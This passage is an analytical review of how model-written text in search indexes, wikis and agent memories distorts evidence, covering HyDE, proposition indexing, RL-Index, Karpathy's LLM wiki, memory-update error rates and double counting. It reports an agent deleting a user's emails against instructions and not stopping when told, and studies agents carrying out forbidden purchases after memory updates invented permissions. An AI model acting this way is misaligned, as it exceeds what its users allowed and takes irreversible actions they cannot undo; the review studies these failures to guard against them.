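If a question serves only as a search key, its presupposition can distort the ranking but can't add a claim to the evidence. The harm is greater if the question is in the payload. Suppose a technician asks "Has Pump 7 ever had a bearing failure?" The reader model receives the memo followed by "Why did Pump 7's bearing fail?", with no sign that a model wrote the last line. It could easily treat that line as an engineer's note in the log and answer yes. Because the false premise comes from the index and not from the technician's question, the technician has no reason to suspect it.

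A relevance filter may not catch this. The question about the bearing's failure concerns the right pump and part, so a model that scores relevance could rate it highly. A better safeguard is to ask the writer model for questions that presuppose less. "Did Pump 7's bearing fail?" would match many of the same searches and presupposes only that the pump has a bearing. A developer could also have a model list each question's presuppositions as plain statements and check those against the passage. None of the doc2query papers tests either idea.

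### Inventing an answer and discarding it

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, leave the documents alone and change the query. Their method, HyDE (short for hypothetical document embeddings), has a model write a passage that answers the user's question, without any source to read. The program can ask for several such passages, *d₁* to *d_N*. It embeds them and averages their vectors with the vector of the question *q*:

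v = [f(d₁) + … + f(d_N) + f(q)] / (N + 1)

where *f* is the embedding model. It then fetches the real documents whose vectors are closest to *v* and discards the invented ones.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how long it takes to remove a wisdom tooth. The model invents a passage giving a range of 30 minutes to two hours. The search then finds a real passage, which gives a few minutes for some removals and 20 minutes or longer for others. The invented figures look wrong, but they do no harm because the search returns only the real passage. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the invented text is likely to contain errors, and they expect the embedding to filter out much of the false detail. On a standard web-search test, HyDE raised nDCG@10 from 44.5 to 61.3 with the same embedding model.

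HyDE relies only on model belief but keeps it out of the index and the evidence. It may still depend on that belief being right. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, asked whether the passages HyDE generates are really hypothetical or reproduce facts the models learned in training. Seven models wrote passages for the claims in three fact-checking benchmarks, using HyDE and a similar method called Query2doc. GPT-4o-mini judged that the benchmark's own evidence entailed at least one sentence in the passage for 28% to 84% of claims, depending on the model, method and benchmark.

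HyDE's gains were concentrated in claims for which the invented passage contained an entailed sentence. On FEVER, a benchmark built from Wikipedia, ordinary embedding search found 26.8% of the correct evidence in its top five results. HyDE with GPT-4o-mini found 40.0% when the passage contained an entailed sentence and 23.4% when it didn't. On SciFact, which uses scientific abstracts, ordinary search found 55.1%, while HyDE found 68.4% with an entailed sentence and 50.8% without one.

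This comparison is weak because the figures for ordinary search cover all the claims, and those for which GPT-4o-mini couldn't produce the evidence may be harder for any search method. HyDE may therefore not have made those searches worse. Yoon and colleagues also don't claim to have shown that training data caused the gains, and they tested only fact-checking. Still, the pattern was similar for all seven models, and it suggests that HyDE is least useful for niche or new information, such as a factory's maintenance log, because no model learned about Pump 7 in training. Doc2query has an advantage here because its model reads the passage before writing anything.

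### Standalone propositions

HyDE generates new text for every search and can discard it afterwards, but a statement written at indexing time stays in the index. Of these statements, propositions are the closest to the source. *Dense X Retrieval* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines a proposition as a statement that expresses a distinct piece of the text's meaning, can't be split further, and includes the context needed to understand it alone.

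Even extracting the proposition "Pump 7's bearing was replaced on 5 March" from the memo involves a small inference, because the memo has only "the bearing" and the model has to work out which pump it belongs to. That is easy in a memo about one pump, but in a log that covers twelve, the model could choose the wrong one.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 split 42,000 passages into propositions and trained a smaller model on the results. They ran the smaller model over English Wikipedia and turned 41 million passages into 257 million propositions of about 11 words each. They also checked the output by hand, on a random sample of 50 passages:

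| Error | GPT-4 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| The passage doesn't fully support the proposition | 3 of 408 (0.7%) | 6 of 445 (1.3%) |
| The proposition doesn't make sense alone | 20 of 408 (4.9%) | 14 of 445 (3.1%) |

These rates are low, but at 1.3% the full index would contain about 3.5 million unsupported propositions. The estimate is rough, since six errors in 445 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 2.9%. The propositions that don't make sense alone can also mislead. "It was shut down on 3 March" is true of Pump 7, but a reader model that receives it next to a sentence about Pump 8 may attribute the shutdown to Pump 8.

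Chen and colleagues tried propositions both as search keys and as the text returned by the search. In the first test, the system searched the propositions but returned the Wikipedia passages they came from. The share of questions with the answer in the top five passages rose from 43.0% to 52.7% with an embedding model called Contriever, and from 65.2% to 68.0% with a stronger model, GTR. The reader model in this test received only source text, and its answers improved too.

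In the second test, the prompt contained the propositions themselves, up to a limit of 500 tokens. The reader model, LLaMA-2-7B, was 2.7 to 4.1 percentage points more accurate than with passages, depending on the embedding model. But whole sentences copied from Wikipedia improved accuracy by 1.6 to 2.4 points under the same limit, so more than half of the benefit came from using shorter pieces of text, which requires no rewriting.

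The remaining benefit probably matters less now. Propositions help because more of them fit within a small token limit, and Chen and colleagues found that the advantage shrank as the limit grew. Current models can read far more than 500 tokens, so a developer can usually search propositions and give the reader model the passages they came from.

### Purposes and ready-made answers

Chen, Wolfson and colleagues (2025), in *EnrichIndex*, move further from the source by having GPT-4o-mini write a summary of each document or database table, a description of its purpose, and up to 20 question-answer pairs. Each kind of text has its own index. The system scores each item by adding up the query's similarity to the original and to each kind of generated text, with weights tuned on sample questions. It then returns the original item, so a reader model connected to it would receive source text. The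 researchers tested only search and reranking, not a reader model's answers.

The gains were largest for tables, whose column names are often jargon. In one example, a user asks about the latest traded value of a stock. The relevant table's columns share no words with the question, and an ordinary embedding search ranks the table 36th. The generated text describes it as a record of financial assets and trading, which raises it to second. Across three collections of tables, average nDCG@10 rose from 43.3 to 50.5. On BRIGHT, a benchmark where matching questions to relevant documents takes some reasoning, the average rose from 14.1 to 15.5, although word search alone became slightly worse.

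On BRIGHT, the description of purpose helped more than the summary or the question-answer pairs when each was used alone. This description is a model's guess about how someone might use a text, so it is arguably the most speculative of the three. A guess can work very well as a search key because a key only has to resemble what users ask. It is therefore risky to treat good search results as evidence that the generated text is accurate.

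*EnrichIndex* reports no check of whether the generated text was true. The question-answer pairs most need such a check, because each answer states something as fact. The prompt for tables permits answers that draw on "implicit knowledge" and asks for some questions that require summarization or aggregation, such as a total. But the paper's search experiments represent each table by its name, its columns and five randomly chosen rows. If the model that writes the pairs receives the same sample, it can't calculate a total for the whole table, and any total it gives is a guess.

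A wrong question-answer pair does limited damage as a search key, but if a developer passed the pairs to a reader model, the model could copy their wrong answers.

### Rationales trained to match queries

RL-Index trains its writer model to produce text that a search will find. For each document, a small Llama model writes a rationale made up of key points and an explanation of how the document could meet a user's need. The training uses about 30,000 pairs of queries and relevant documents. For a query *Q*, a document *D* and a version *D̃* with the generated rationale, the reward is

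R = sim(Q, D̃) − sim(Q, D)

where *sim* is the similarity between two vectors. The model writes 16 versions for each document, and the training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

This reward doesn't depend on whether the rationale is true. Suppose one training pair matched the query "Why do pump bearings fail?" with the Pump 7 memo. The rationale "This log shows how vibration revealed a failing bearing" would probably get a higher reward than "This log records a shutdown and a bearing replacement", because it is closer to the query. A separate training term penalizes the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, but that term doesn't compare the rationale with the document either.

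The training improves search. With the Qwen embedding model, nDCG@10 on BRIGHT rose from 23.3 to 25.7. Rationales from the same Llama model without the training lowered it to 17.2. RL-Index is also fast, because the model does its reasoning before anyone asks a question. A search with one of the smaller embedding models took about 80 milliseconds, compared with 7.7 seconds for a system that reasons about each query as it arrives.

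Unlike EnrichIndex, RL-Index appears to give the generated text to the reader model. Lei and colleagues credit part of the improvement in answers to the "richer context" that the rationales provide. GPT-4o graded the answers against reference answers. The average score rose from 71.5 to 74.4 with GPT-5 as the reader model and from 62.5 to 64.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Llama 3.3 70B, the average rose only from 55.8 to 56.6, and scores fell in three of the seven subjects.

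One of their case studies shows how a rationale can help. A user asks how a consumer would choose between two lotteries. The relevant document defines stochastic dominance and gives some links, but doesn't explain how to apply the concept. The rationale adds that economists can use it to rank gambles. This is true and is what the reader model needs to answer the question. But the explanation probably comes from the writer model's training, and a user who follows a citation to the original document won't find it there. If the writer model had been wrong about the economics, the reader model would have received the error in the same form.

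Lei and colleagues argue that each explanation can be traced to "verified document content" because the model derives it from key points it has already extracted. But the model also writes those key points, and the researchers do not report checking either the key points or the explanations against the documents.

We also can't tell from their results how much of the improvement in answers came from finding better documents and how much came from the reader model seeing the rationales. To separate the two, they could search with the rationales and then show the reader model only the original documents. RL-Index already keeps the originals and the rationales in separate indexes, so the experiment would only require changing the prompt. If the answers stayed as good, there would be little reason to show the rationales to the reader model.

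## Memories and wikis that a model keeps rewriting

RL-Index's writer model produces each rationale once, with the document in front of it. An AI agent that works with someone for months needs a memory that changes. If a user gets promoted or a manager withdraws a permission, the agent has to revise what it has stored. Many systems do this by *incremental updating*: they give the writer model the old memory and the new information, but not the earlier conversations. The memory after session *t* is then

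Mₜ = W(Mₜ₋₁, Bₜ)

where *W* is the writer model and *Bₜ* is the new material. A system that writes its memory in one pass from the full history *H* computes M = W(H) instead. With incremental updating, an error in one version of the memory becomes part of the input for the next.

### From conversation to stored memory

*Beyond Downstream QA* (Toma, de Kernier and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps most memory systems share. A model reads the new conversation or document and extracts statements from it. The program embeds each statement and looks for the most similar one already in the store. A model then decides whether the new statement creates a new entry, reinforces the old one, updates it, conflicts with it or adds nothing. For an update, the model merges the two into a new sentence, which becomes the current entry. Some systems also have the model reflect, which means reading many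 entries and writing general lessons from them.

Suppose an agent has stored "Pump 7's bearing was replaced on 5 March", and a technician later mentions that the pump is noisy. The model might merge the two into "Pump 7 is noisy despite its new bearing", which is still fair. After another noise complaint, it might write "Pump 7's new bearing is faulty", and a later reflection might produce "Pump 7 wears out bearings quickly", which nobody told the agent. If the system keeps only the latest wording, nobody can find out where that claim came from.

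Toma and colleagues tested one such system on 30 invented histories of changing facts, such as a customer's plans to move a database. They compared the store with the correct facts after each document. The system chose the right operation only 20% of the time. When a new document merely confirmed a stored fact, the system changed the fact in 22% of cases. These errors were hard to detect from the agent's answers to questions.

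To find out which step causes the most trouble, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, built a test that scores extraction, updating and answering separately. It simulates long conversations between 20 invented users and an assistant, with about 15,000 statements that a memory system should store and 3,467 questions about them. The researchers also planted false statements, which the assistant mentions and the user never confirms. GPT-4o judged the results. These are the scores on the shorter of the test's two versions:

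| System | Correct statements stored | Accuracy of what it stored | Planted falsehoods kept out | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74% | 60% | 45% | 62% | 67% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 61% | 57% | 26% | 53% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 61% | 52% | 16% | 54% |
| Memobase | 15% | 32% | 81% | 5% | 35% |
| Zep | not measured | not measured | not measured | 47% | 55% |

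The systems rarely made a wrong update (about 1% of the time or less), but they missed between 37% and 94% of the updates they should have made. Chen and colleagues attribute the missed updates mainly to extraction, because a system can't update a statement it never stored. They also warn that the low rate of wrong updates proves little when so few statements reach the update step.

Storing more doesn't solve the problem. MemOS found the most correct statements, but it also let in the most planted falsehoods, at 55%. When the researchers padded the conversations with unrelated chat, it let in 71%. Some of the researchers work at MemTensor, the company behind MemOS, so its lead over its rivals needs independent confirmation. In one of the paper's examples, the assistant wrongly recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark supported her. The user replies by thanking Linda and Joseph, but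 the memory system stores Mark. In the next conversation, the assistant can retrieve its own mistake as a fact the user stated.

### Karpathy's LLM wiki

*LLM Wiki* (Karpathy, 2026) proposes a similar kind of memory for documents. Andrej Karpathy posted the text on 4 April for people to give to their own AI agents. He objects that ordinary RAG makes the model start from scratch with every question. In his pattern, the model combines documents as they arrive and keeps the result.

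The pattern has three layers. The first is a folder of raw sources, which the model reads but never changes. The second is a wiki of linked pages, which the model writes and maintains. The third, which Karpathy calls the schema, is a file of instructions on how to format pages and carry out routine tasks. When the user adds a source, the model summarises it on a new page and revises the relevant existing pages. A single source might affect 10 to 15 pages.

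Karpathy also recommends filing good answers back into the wiki as new pages, so that a user's explorations "compound in the knowledge base just like ingested sources do". This is convenient, but it treats filed answers as equal to sources. A filed answer is model-written text based on other model-written pages, and later answers can draw on it.

Karpathy includes safeguards. The raw sources stay intact, so a user can check a page against them, and answers include citations. The model records each change in a log that it may add to but not edit, and the wiki is stored in Git, a version-control system that can restore any earlier page. He prefers to add one source at a time, read the summaries and check the edits, though he says others may process many sources at once with less supervision.

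The last safeguard is a periodic check that he calls linting, after the programs that look for mistakes in code. The model looks for contradictions between pages, claims superseded by newer sources, pages that nothing links to, missing pages and gaps that a web search could fill. None of these checks has the model reread an old source to see whether the wiki still reports it correctly. If a model misreads a source and copies the mistake to twelve pages, those pages agree with each other and can pass the check.

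*The Wiki That Thinks*, an essay on the pattern, calls this "false coherence". It points to a theorem called the data processing inequality. If a model writes page *Y* from source *X*, and later writes page *Z* from *Y* alone, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where *I* measures how much one text reveals about another. In other words, rewriting a page can't bring back a detail that an earlier version lost. The model has to return to the source. Karpathy's raw folder makes that possible, but his instructions don't require it during maintenance.

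The best-known objection is Nate Jones's argument, in *Karpathy's viral AI wiki has a flaw*, that a neglected wiki is more dangerous than a neglected database. According to the blogger aksel's summary in *Karpathy's LLM Wiki* (2026), a neglected database develops gaps that users can notice, while a neglected wiki's old conclusions gradually become wrong but still read like confident, finished prose. Jones would keep the original information in a database and regenerate the wiki from it, so that people correct errors only in the data. Another critic in aksel's collection would let the model add notes but never modify them.

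This objection is about neglect, but careful maintenance is also risky because each round is another rewrite. A commenter under Karpathy's post asked how to stop hallucinations from "slowly becoming the 'ground truth'" over many updates. Aksel found a similar question elsewhere in the thread and judged that nobody had answered it properly.

Some users have since added stricter rules. A writer at R&D World describes a wiki of about 760 pages in which every factual sentence needs a citation, and scripts block pages that break the rules. The citations show readers where to check each sentence, but a script that only detects a citation can't confirm that the source supports the sentence. The writer still checks facts by hand, and after a month the wiki took about as much time to maintain as it saved. A research system in *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) goes further by keeping an "Error Book".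 When it finds a recurring mistake, such as an unsupported fact or two pages that contradict each other, it records the likely cause, adds a rule to the prompts for later pages and repairs the affected pages.

### How errors add up

Suppose each rewrite corrupts a given statement with probability *p*, and no later rewrite repairs it. The probability that the statement survives *n* rewrites is

(1 − p)ⁿ

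If each rewrite has a 2% chance of corrupting a statement (*p* = 2%), about a third of statements will be corrupt after 20 rewrites, since 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67. A reviewer who compared any single rewrite with the version before it would find it 98% accurate.

The number of rewrites matters as much as the error rate, and it varies a lot within a wiki. In a wiki with 100 sources and 300 pages, about the size Karpathy has in mind, the average page is rewritten four times if the model rewrites 12 pages for each source, and 92% of the page's statements survive. But if the model rewrites an overview page for every new source, only 13% of that page's statements survive all 100 rewrites. The overview is probably the page that people and models read first. An agent that changes only one line would do much less damage, since the formula applies only to text that the model writes out again.

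The 2% rate is only an illustration, but experiments on long editing jobs offer a comparison. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models real documents from 52 professional fields, asked for a change, and then asked the models to reverse it. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into files by category and then merge them back. A perfect model would return the original. After 20 such edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost between 19% and 29% of the content. A constant loss of 1.1% to 1.7% per edit would produce the same totals.

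Splitting and merging a ledger is harder than most memory updates, and newer models may do better. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 5.8% in the first two edits and 27% over all 20, less than the 45% it would have lost at a steady rate. According to VentureBeat, about 80% of the damage came from a few large failures rather than many small ones. A memory might stay accurate through many updates and then lose a whole group of entries in one.

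Laban and colleagues expected that tools for reading files, writing files and running code might help, because a model could then change only the relevant part. The four models they tested with these tools did worse, by 6 percentage points on average. The models mostly kept writing out whole files. The researchers used a basic set-up, and a better one might change the result.

### The same experience, written once or many times

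Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested agents that write lessons for themselves after each task. Their clearest experiment used 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a model has to work out a rule from examples. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 without memory. The researchers then had it update its lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solution provided. After ten passes through the set, it solved only 53% of the puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it continued to solve every one, even after refreshing those lessons 50 times.

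The model and the puzzles were the same in both cases, so the damage must have come from the way the model updated its memory. To narrow down the cause, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could do during an update, on a larger set of puzzles:

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
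| Only add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Banning rewriting raised accuracy by 6.8 points, and hiding the old lessons raised it by another 20. These figures suggest that showing the model its old lessons may do more damage than rewriting, which the researchers call the most damaging single step. A model apparently writes worse conclusions when it reads its earlier ones before looking at new evidence. Even with both precautions, accuracy stayed 6.6 points below that of the raw records, because the model had already lost information when it first wrote each lesson.

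Stronger models show the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues let four models freely inspect, revise and delete entries in their own memories. All four improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 started at 40%, peaked at 58% and ended at 48%, and was the only model to finish above its starting score.

These memories hold advice, which can fail without being false. A lesson that works for one kind of puzzle becomes harmful when a rewrite drops the words that limited it to that kind. Facts can lose such limits too, as when "approved for lunches only" becomes "approved". Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the raw records as evidence and letting the model summarise them only when there is a reason to. They concede that raw records grow without limit, so agents must eventually summarise them.

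### The deleted emails

In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw deleted a large number of emails belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, even though it was supposed to ask first. According to Goldman's Fortune article, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026), Yue had run the agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble before giving it access to her real one. It ignored her instructions to stop deleting messages, and she had to run to the computer to intervene. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

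Willison (2026) quotes Yue's explanation. She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost that instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that compaction happens when a long session fills the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. The system then compresses the earlier text so that it can continue, leaving derived text that in this case lacked Yue's instruction to wait.

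The lost instruction explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it carried on after Yue told it to stop. She also said she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find but might have missed one. Her diagnosis is plausible, but no one has published a test of it.

### Permissions that nobody gave

Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, cite Yue's case as an example of a wider problem. An agent's memory often records what the agent may do, and a faulty update can turn a forbidden action into a permitted one, even with no attacker involved. They built a test, EAL-Bench, to measure how often this happens.

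In one of its cases, a manager allows a buyer to spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a supplier called TableWorks. A later message narrows the permission to lunches. A record in the company's purchasing software then lists TableWorks under "lunches and reception refreshments". The record cannot grant permission, but the writer model adds refreshments to the stored permission. When somebody asks for $6,000 of reception refreshments, the agent checks its memory and places the order.

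Seven models wrote the memories: Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.2, Grok 4.3, Qwen-Plus, Inkling and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each read an invented history of 5 to 18 blocks of messages in which permissions changed. The histories covered purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. A reader model then received a request and the finished memory, but not the history, and decided whether to act. The requests came in pairs that differed in one detail, so that one was allowed and the other wasn't. A program tracked the real permissions and scored the result.

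In an initial check with a correct memory, the two reader models, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, carried out every allowed request and refused every forbidden one. Any later mistakes should therefore come from the memory.

Cerruti and colleagues compared free text with "typed" memory, which stores each permission as a structured record with fixed fields and references to its sources. They also compared writing the memory once from the full history with updating it block by block. The first four columns of figures give the share of forbidden requests that the reader models carried out:

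| Memory | Purchasing | Cybersecurity | Finance | Average | Allowed requests carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, written once | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, incremental | 16.5% | 6.1% | 22.0% | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Typed, written once | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Typed, incremental | 26.6% | 10.5% | 45.9% | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Typed, rebuilt every three blocks | 5.6% | 6.6% | 0.7% | 4.3% | 96.0% |
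| Typed with a notes field, incremental | 14.0% | 14.0% | 16.2% | 14.7% | 93.3% |

Incremental updating made both kinds of memory much less safe. The agents still carried out more than 90% of allowed requests on average, so a company that checked only task completion would notice little wrong.

A forbidden action of this kind takes two steps. The memory must contain a false permission (*F*), and the reader model must act on it (*G*). The probability of both is

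P(F) × P(G | F)

With incremental typed memory, the first term was highest in finance, at 45.4%. The second was 99.0%. Their product, about 45%, accounts for nearly all of the 45.9% in the table. When the researchers replaced the faulty memories with correct ones and repeated the requests, the reader models carried out 1 forbidden request in 390 trials. Swapping one reader model for the other changed the rates by less than a percentage point. A more careful reader model probably wouldn't help, since it would have no evidence that the permission is false.

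### Why structured records did worse

Typed memory stores structured records that a program can check. It was slightly safer than free text on average when the writer models saw the full history. When they updated the memory incrementally, typed memory was worse than free text in all three fields, and its average rate of forbidden actions was nearly double.

Cerruti and colleagues don't fully explain the difference, but they identify two ways in which false permissions arise. In purchasing and finance, the writer models mostly treated a restatement wrongly as a new permission, as with TableWorks. A separate set of purchasing histories confirmed this cause. When nobody repeated a superseded permission, the models formed false permissions for 0.5% of forbidden requests. The rate was 17.5% with two repetitions and 13.4% with four, so it didn't rise steadily with repetition.

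Free text may offer some protection because a model can write "the purchasing software also lists refreshments" without deciding whether refreshments are permitted. A record with a field for permitted categories requires the model to decide, and the next update starts from that decision. The results for typed memory with a notes field fit this explanation in purchasing and finance, where forbidden actions fell by about half or more, but not in cybersecurity, where they rose.

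In cybersecurity, the main cause was instead failed updates. The writer model tried to record a real change, but its update didn't fit the required format or failed to apply. After one failed attempt at a correction, the system kept the old memory. If the lost update withdrew a permission, the permission stayed in force. Strict formats give a model more ways to fail like this, so a system that rejects a malformed update should probably stop and alert someone.

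A program can find errors in typed memory by comparing each record with the real permissions, an advantage that the averages don't show. EAL-Bench could measure false permissions directly only in typed memory. The records also cited their sources, as Jin and colleagues' design for agent memories requires, but a correct citation didn't guarantee a correct record. The researchers deleted every record that cited anyone without the power to grant permissions. Forbidden actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but allowed actions also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%, because many valid permissions also cited a colleague. Some false permissions survived because they cited the right manager but misreported what the manager had allowed.

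### Instructions, logs and rebuilding

Telling the writer models to record only those permissions that an authorised person had granted cut forbidden actions from 26.6% to 8.5% in purchasing and from 45.9% to 11.8% in finance. In cybersecurity, it raised them from 10.5% to 20.4%, because the models produced more malformed updates when given the instruction. The researchers don't know why.

Having the model try several times helped a little. In a purchasing test, each writer model produced eight candidate memories and chose one. At least one candidate was exactly right in 54% of cases, but the model picked an exact one in only 24%. Once an error had entered an incremental typed memory, it persisted in 98% of cases. If the other 2% is the chance of repair at each update, and the chance of corruption is also 2%, 72% of statements would be correct after 20 rewrites, compared with 67% in the earlier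 calculation without repair.

An agent's own records can add to the problem. In another test, the system added a line to the history after each request, stating what the agent had decided, and the writer model updated the memory from it. Over three rounds, the models created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log, compared with 4 when the added lines had no content. The share of allowed requests that the agents carried out was 14.3 percentage points lower than in the comparison group, while forbidden actions rose by less than three points.

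Rebuilding the memory from the full history every three blocks was the only remedy that reduced forbidden actions in all three fields without blocking much legitimate work. It used 1.2 to 3 times as many input tokens. But its success depends on when the last rebuild occurs, and the finance histories happened to end on one. In a small purchasing test, a rebuild after the last misleading message left forbidden actions at 2.5%. When two incremental updates followed the rebuild, the rate was 48.1%.

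The exact rates may not carry over to a real company, because the histories were invented with help from Claude Opus 4.8 and none of the seven writer models is a leading model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The timing result still suggests rebuilding the memory just before an agent uses it for something important, rather than on a fixed schedule. This is possible only if the system has kept the original messages.

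## Why a derived statement is not a second piece of evidence

Rebuilding a memory from the original messages limits accumulated errors, but one message can still end up in several places. Suppose an inspector leaves a note that Pump 7's bearing looks worn. One model puts the finding in a summary, another rewrites it as a standalone proposition, and an agent records it in its memory. When a technician asks about the bearing, the search returns the note and all three derived texts. All four come from one person's inspection, so their agreement adds no evidence that the bearing is worn, even though it looks like corroboration.

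### One source, four texts

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after = odds before × P(S | H) / P(S | not H)

Here *H* is the claim that the bearing is worn and *S* is the inspector's note. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is the probability of such a note if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If this inspector reports wear on 80% of worn bearings and 20% of sound ones, the ratio is 4, and a technician who started at even odds (50%) should move to 4:1, or 80%.

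Now add a derived text *D*, such as the summary. The likelihood ratio for the two texts together is

P(S, D | H) / P(S, D | not H) = [P(S | H) / P(S | not H)] × [P(D | S, H) / P(D | S, not H)] = 4 × 1

The writer model had no access to the bearing, so once the note exists, it is equally likely to write this summary whether the bearing is sound or worn. The summary therefore contributes a factor of 1, as do the proposition and the memory entry, and the odds stay at 4:1. A reader model that treats the four texts as independent multiplies 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 and gets 256:1, or 99.6%, even though all four depend on one inspector who is wrong one time in five.

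This derivation assumes that the writer models learned nothing about this bearing in training and that the derived texts depend on it only through the note. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows more generally that any number of texts generated solely from a source can't together hold more information about the world than the source does. This follows from the same theorem that limits what a rewritten wiki page can contain. The title refers to Sybil attacks, in which one participant in a network poses as many.

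A reader model usually can't tell from two texts alone whether they share a source. Suppose a search returns two matching statements, each of a kind that is right 80% of the time. If one is a copy of the other, the probability that they are right is 80%. If they are independent, the odds are 16:1 and the probability is 94%. The words are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the words must give the same probability for both, and will be off by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

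Similar wording is a poor guide to shared origin, so removing similarly worded texts is an unreliable fix for double counting. Bara tested a program that groups similar reports and counts each group once. The average number of groups changed by 1.4 when the reports were expressed differently, but by only 0.04 when the number of real sources quadrupled.

News articles pose the same problem, since many repeat a single wire story or press release. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that text similarity linked none of the copies that three language models had reworded. A test based on how many new names a report contains did very well on those rewrites, but it recognized only 17% of the derivatives that occurred naturally. Removing detected copies still helped. When a program kept one report from each chain it detected, the share of planted false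 claims that the model phi4 accepted fell from about 60% to 9% for plain copies and 14% for rewrites, but only to 34% for rewrites that included invented details. Tracing copies is easier in an index than in the news, because the index's own software creates the derived texts and can record each one's source at the time.

### When a derived text does add something

The factor of 1 applies when the reader model already has the source. If the search returns the summary without the note, the summary is the reader's only evidence, and it is at most as strong as the note. Suppose the writer model misreports the inspector's finding 5% of the time, in either direction. A single summary then has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3, which raises a probability of 50% to 77%.

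A second summary, written separately from the same note, raises the combined ratio to 3.96:1, or 79.8%, because two separate misreadings are less likely than one. Further summaries bring the ratio closer to 4:1 but never past it, since rereading the note can't correct a mistake by the inspector. Treating the two summaries as independent would give about 11:1, or 92%.

Bara works out the equivalent for numerical estimates. Suppose the source's own error has variance σ², each reading of it adds an error with variance ν², and the reading errors are independent. The precision of *m* readings combined is

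J = 1 / (σ² + ν²/m)

More readings shrink ν²/m but don't change σ². Readings by the same model also tend to share mistakes. If the reading errors have a correlation of γ, the precision can't exceed 1 / (σ² + γν²), however many readings there are.

Bara had a small Claude model read invented memos about companies' revenue and combine three figures into a total. The errors in different readings had a correlation of 0.72. With the paper's estimates, the formula gives a typical error of about 87 for one reading, where true revenue averages 500. Averaging 32 independent readings would reduce that error to 52, but averaging 32 readings by this model reduces it only to 79.

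When a program treated readings of the same memo as independent, its 95% intervals became far too narrow as readings were added. They contained the company's true revenue 94% of the time with one reading, but only 26% of the time with 32. The shared memo caused this, not the number of readings. The intervals contained the true revenue 40% of the time with 16 readings of one memo, compared with 93% when each of the 16 readings was of a separate memo about the same company.

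A model's conclusion combines the source with the model's prior odds from training. Suppose those odds are 3:1 that a noisy pump has a worn bearing. The inspector's note multiplies them by 4, to 12:1, and the model writes "Pump 7's bearing is worn." If the same model later retrieves that line and treats it as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 12, it multiplies by its prior odds again and reaches 36:1, counting the note once and its training twice. If the note is also in the prompt, the odds become 144:1.

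This kind of double counting is easiest to miss when the source doesn't address the claim. The Pump 7 memo gives no cause for the shutdown, so a model that writes "failed because of a worn bearing" is mostly recording its own expectations. When the model reads that sentence later, the sentence appears to confirm those expectations.

**When one model writes the text and another reads it,** the derived text can carry some evidence, because the writer model's training may have included information that the reader model's did not. The summary that moved Confucius from the American Civil War to ancient China is good evidence about Confucius but bad evidence about the student's essay. The information came from the writer model's training, so citing the essay as its source is wrong. It should also count as only one piece of evidence, however many pages that model writes.

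A second model's opinion is also weaker evidence than a second inspector's, since models learn from much of the same text. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a finding by Kim, Garg and colleagues that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even when their architectures and developers differ. Neither model has any special knowledge of a private matter such as Pump 7. Likewise, when the model had to guess the revenue of one of Bara's invented companies from its name alone, its error was about five times that of always guessing the average.

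The sources entail the derived text, so it gives an ideal reasoner no new information. Real models, however, can fail to work it out. For example, forty maintenance memos entail the number of pumps that needed two new bearings, but a model that reads all forty may miscount.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) examined how models combine old observations with new ones. In nearly all their written reasoning, the models added the old and new counts and calculated a proportion from the total. Some prompts gave the old count in a summary, while others gave the full record and left the model to count. The errors came from counting. When a miscount changed the answer, Qwen3.8-27B's answer followed its own written count in 179 of 183 cases. A correct total in the index would therefore spare the reader model the step it is most likely to get wrong, but an incorrect total would probably carry over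 into its answer.

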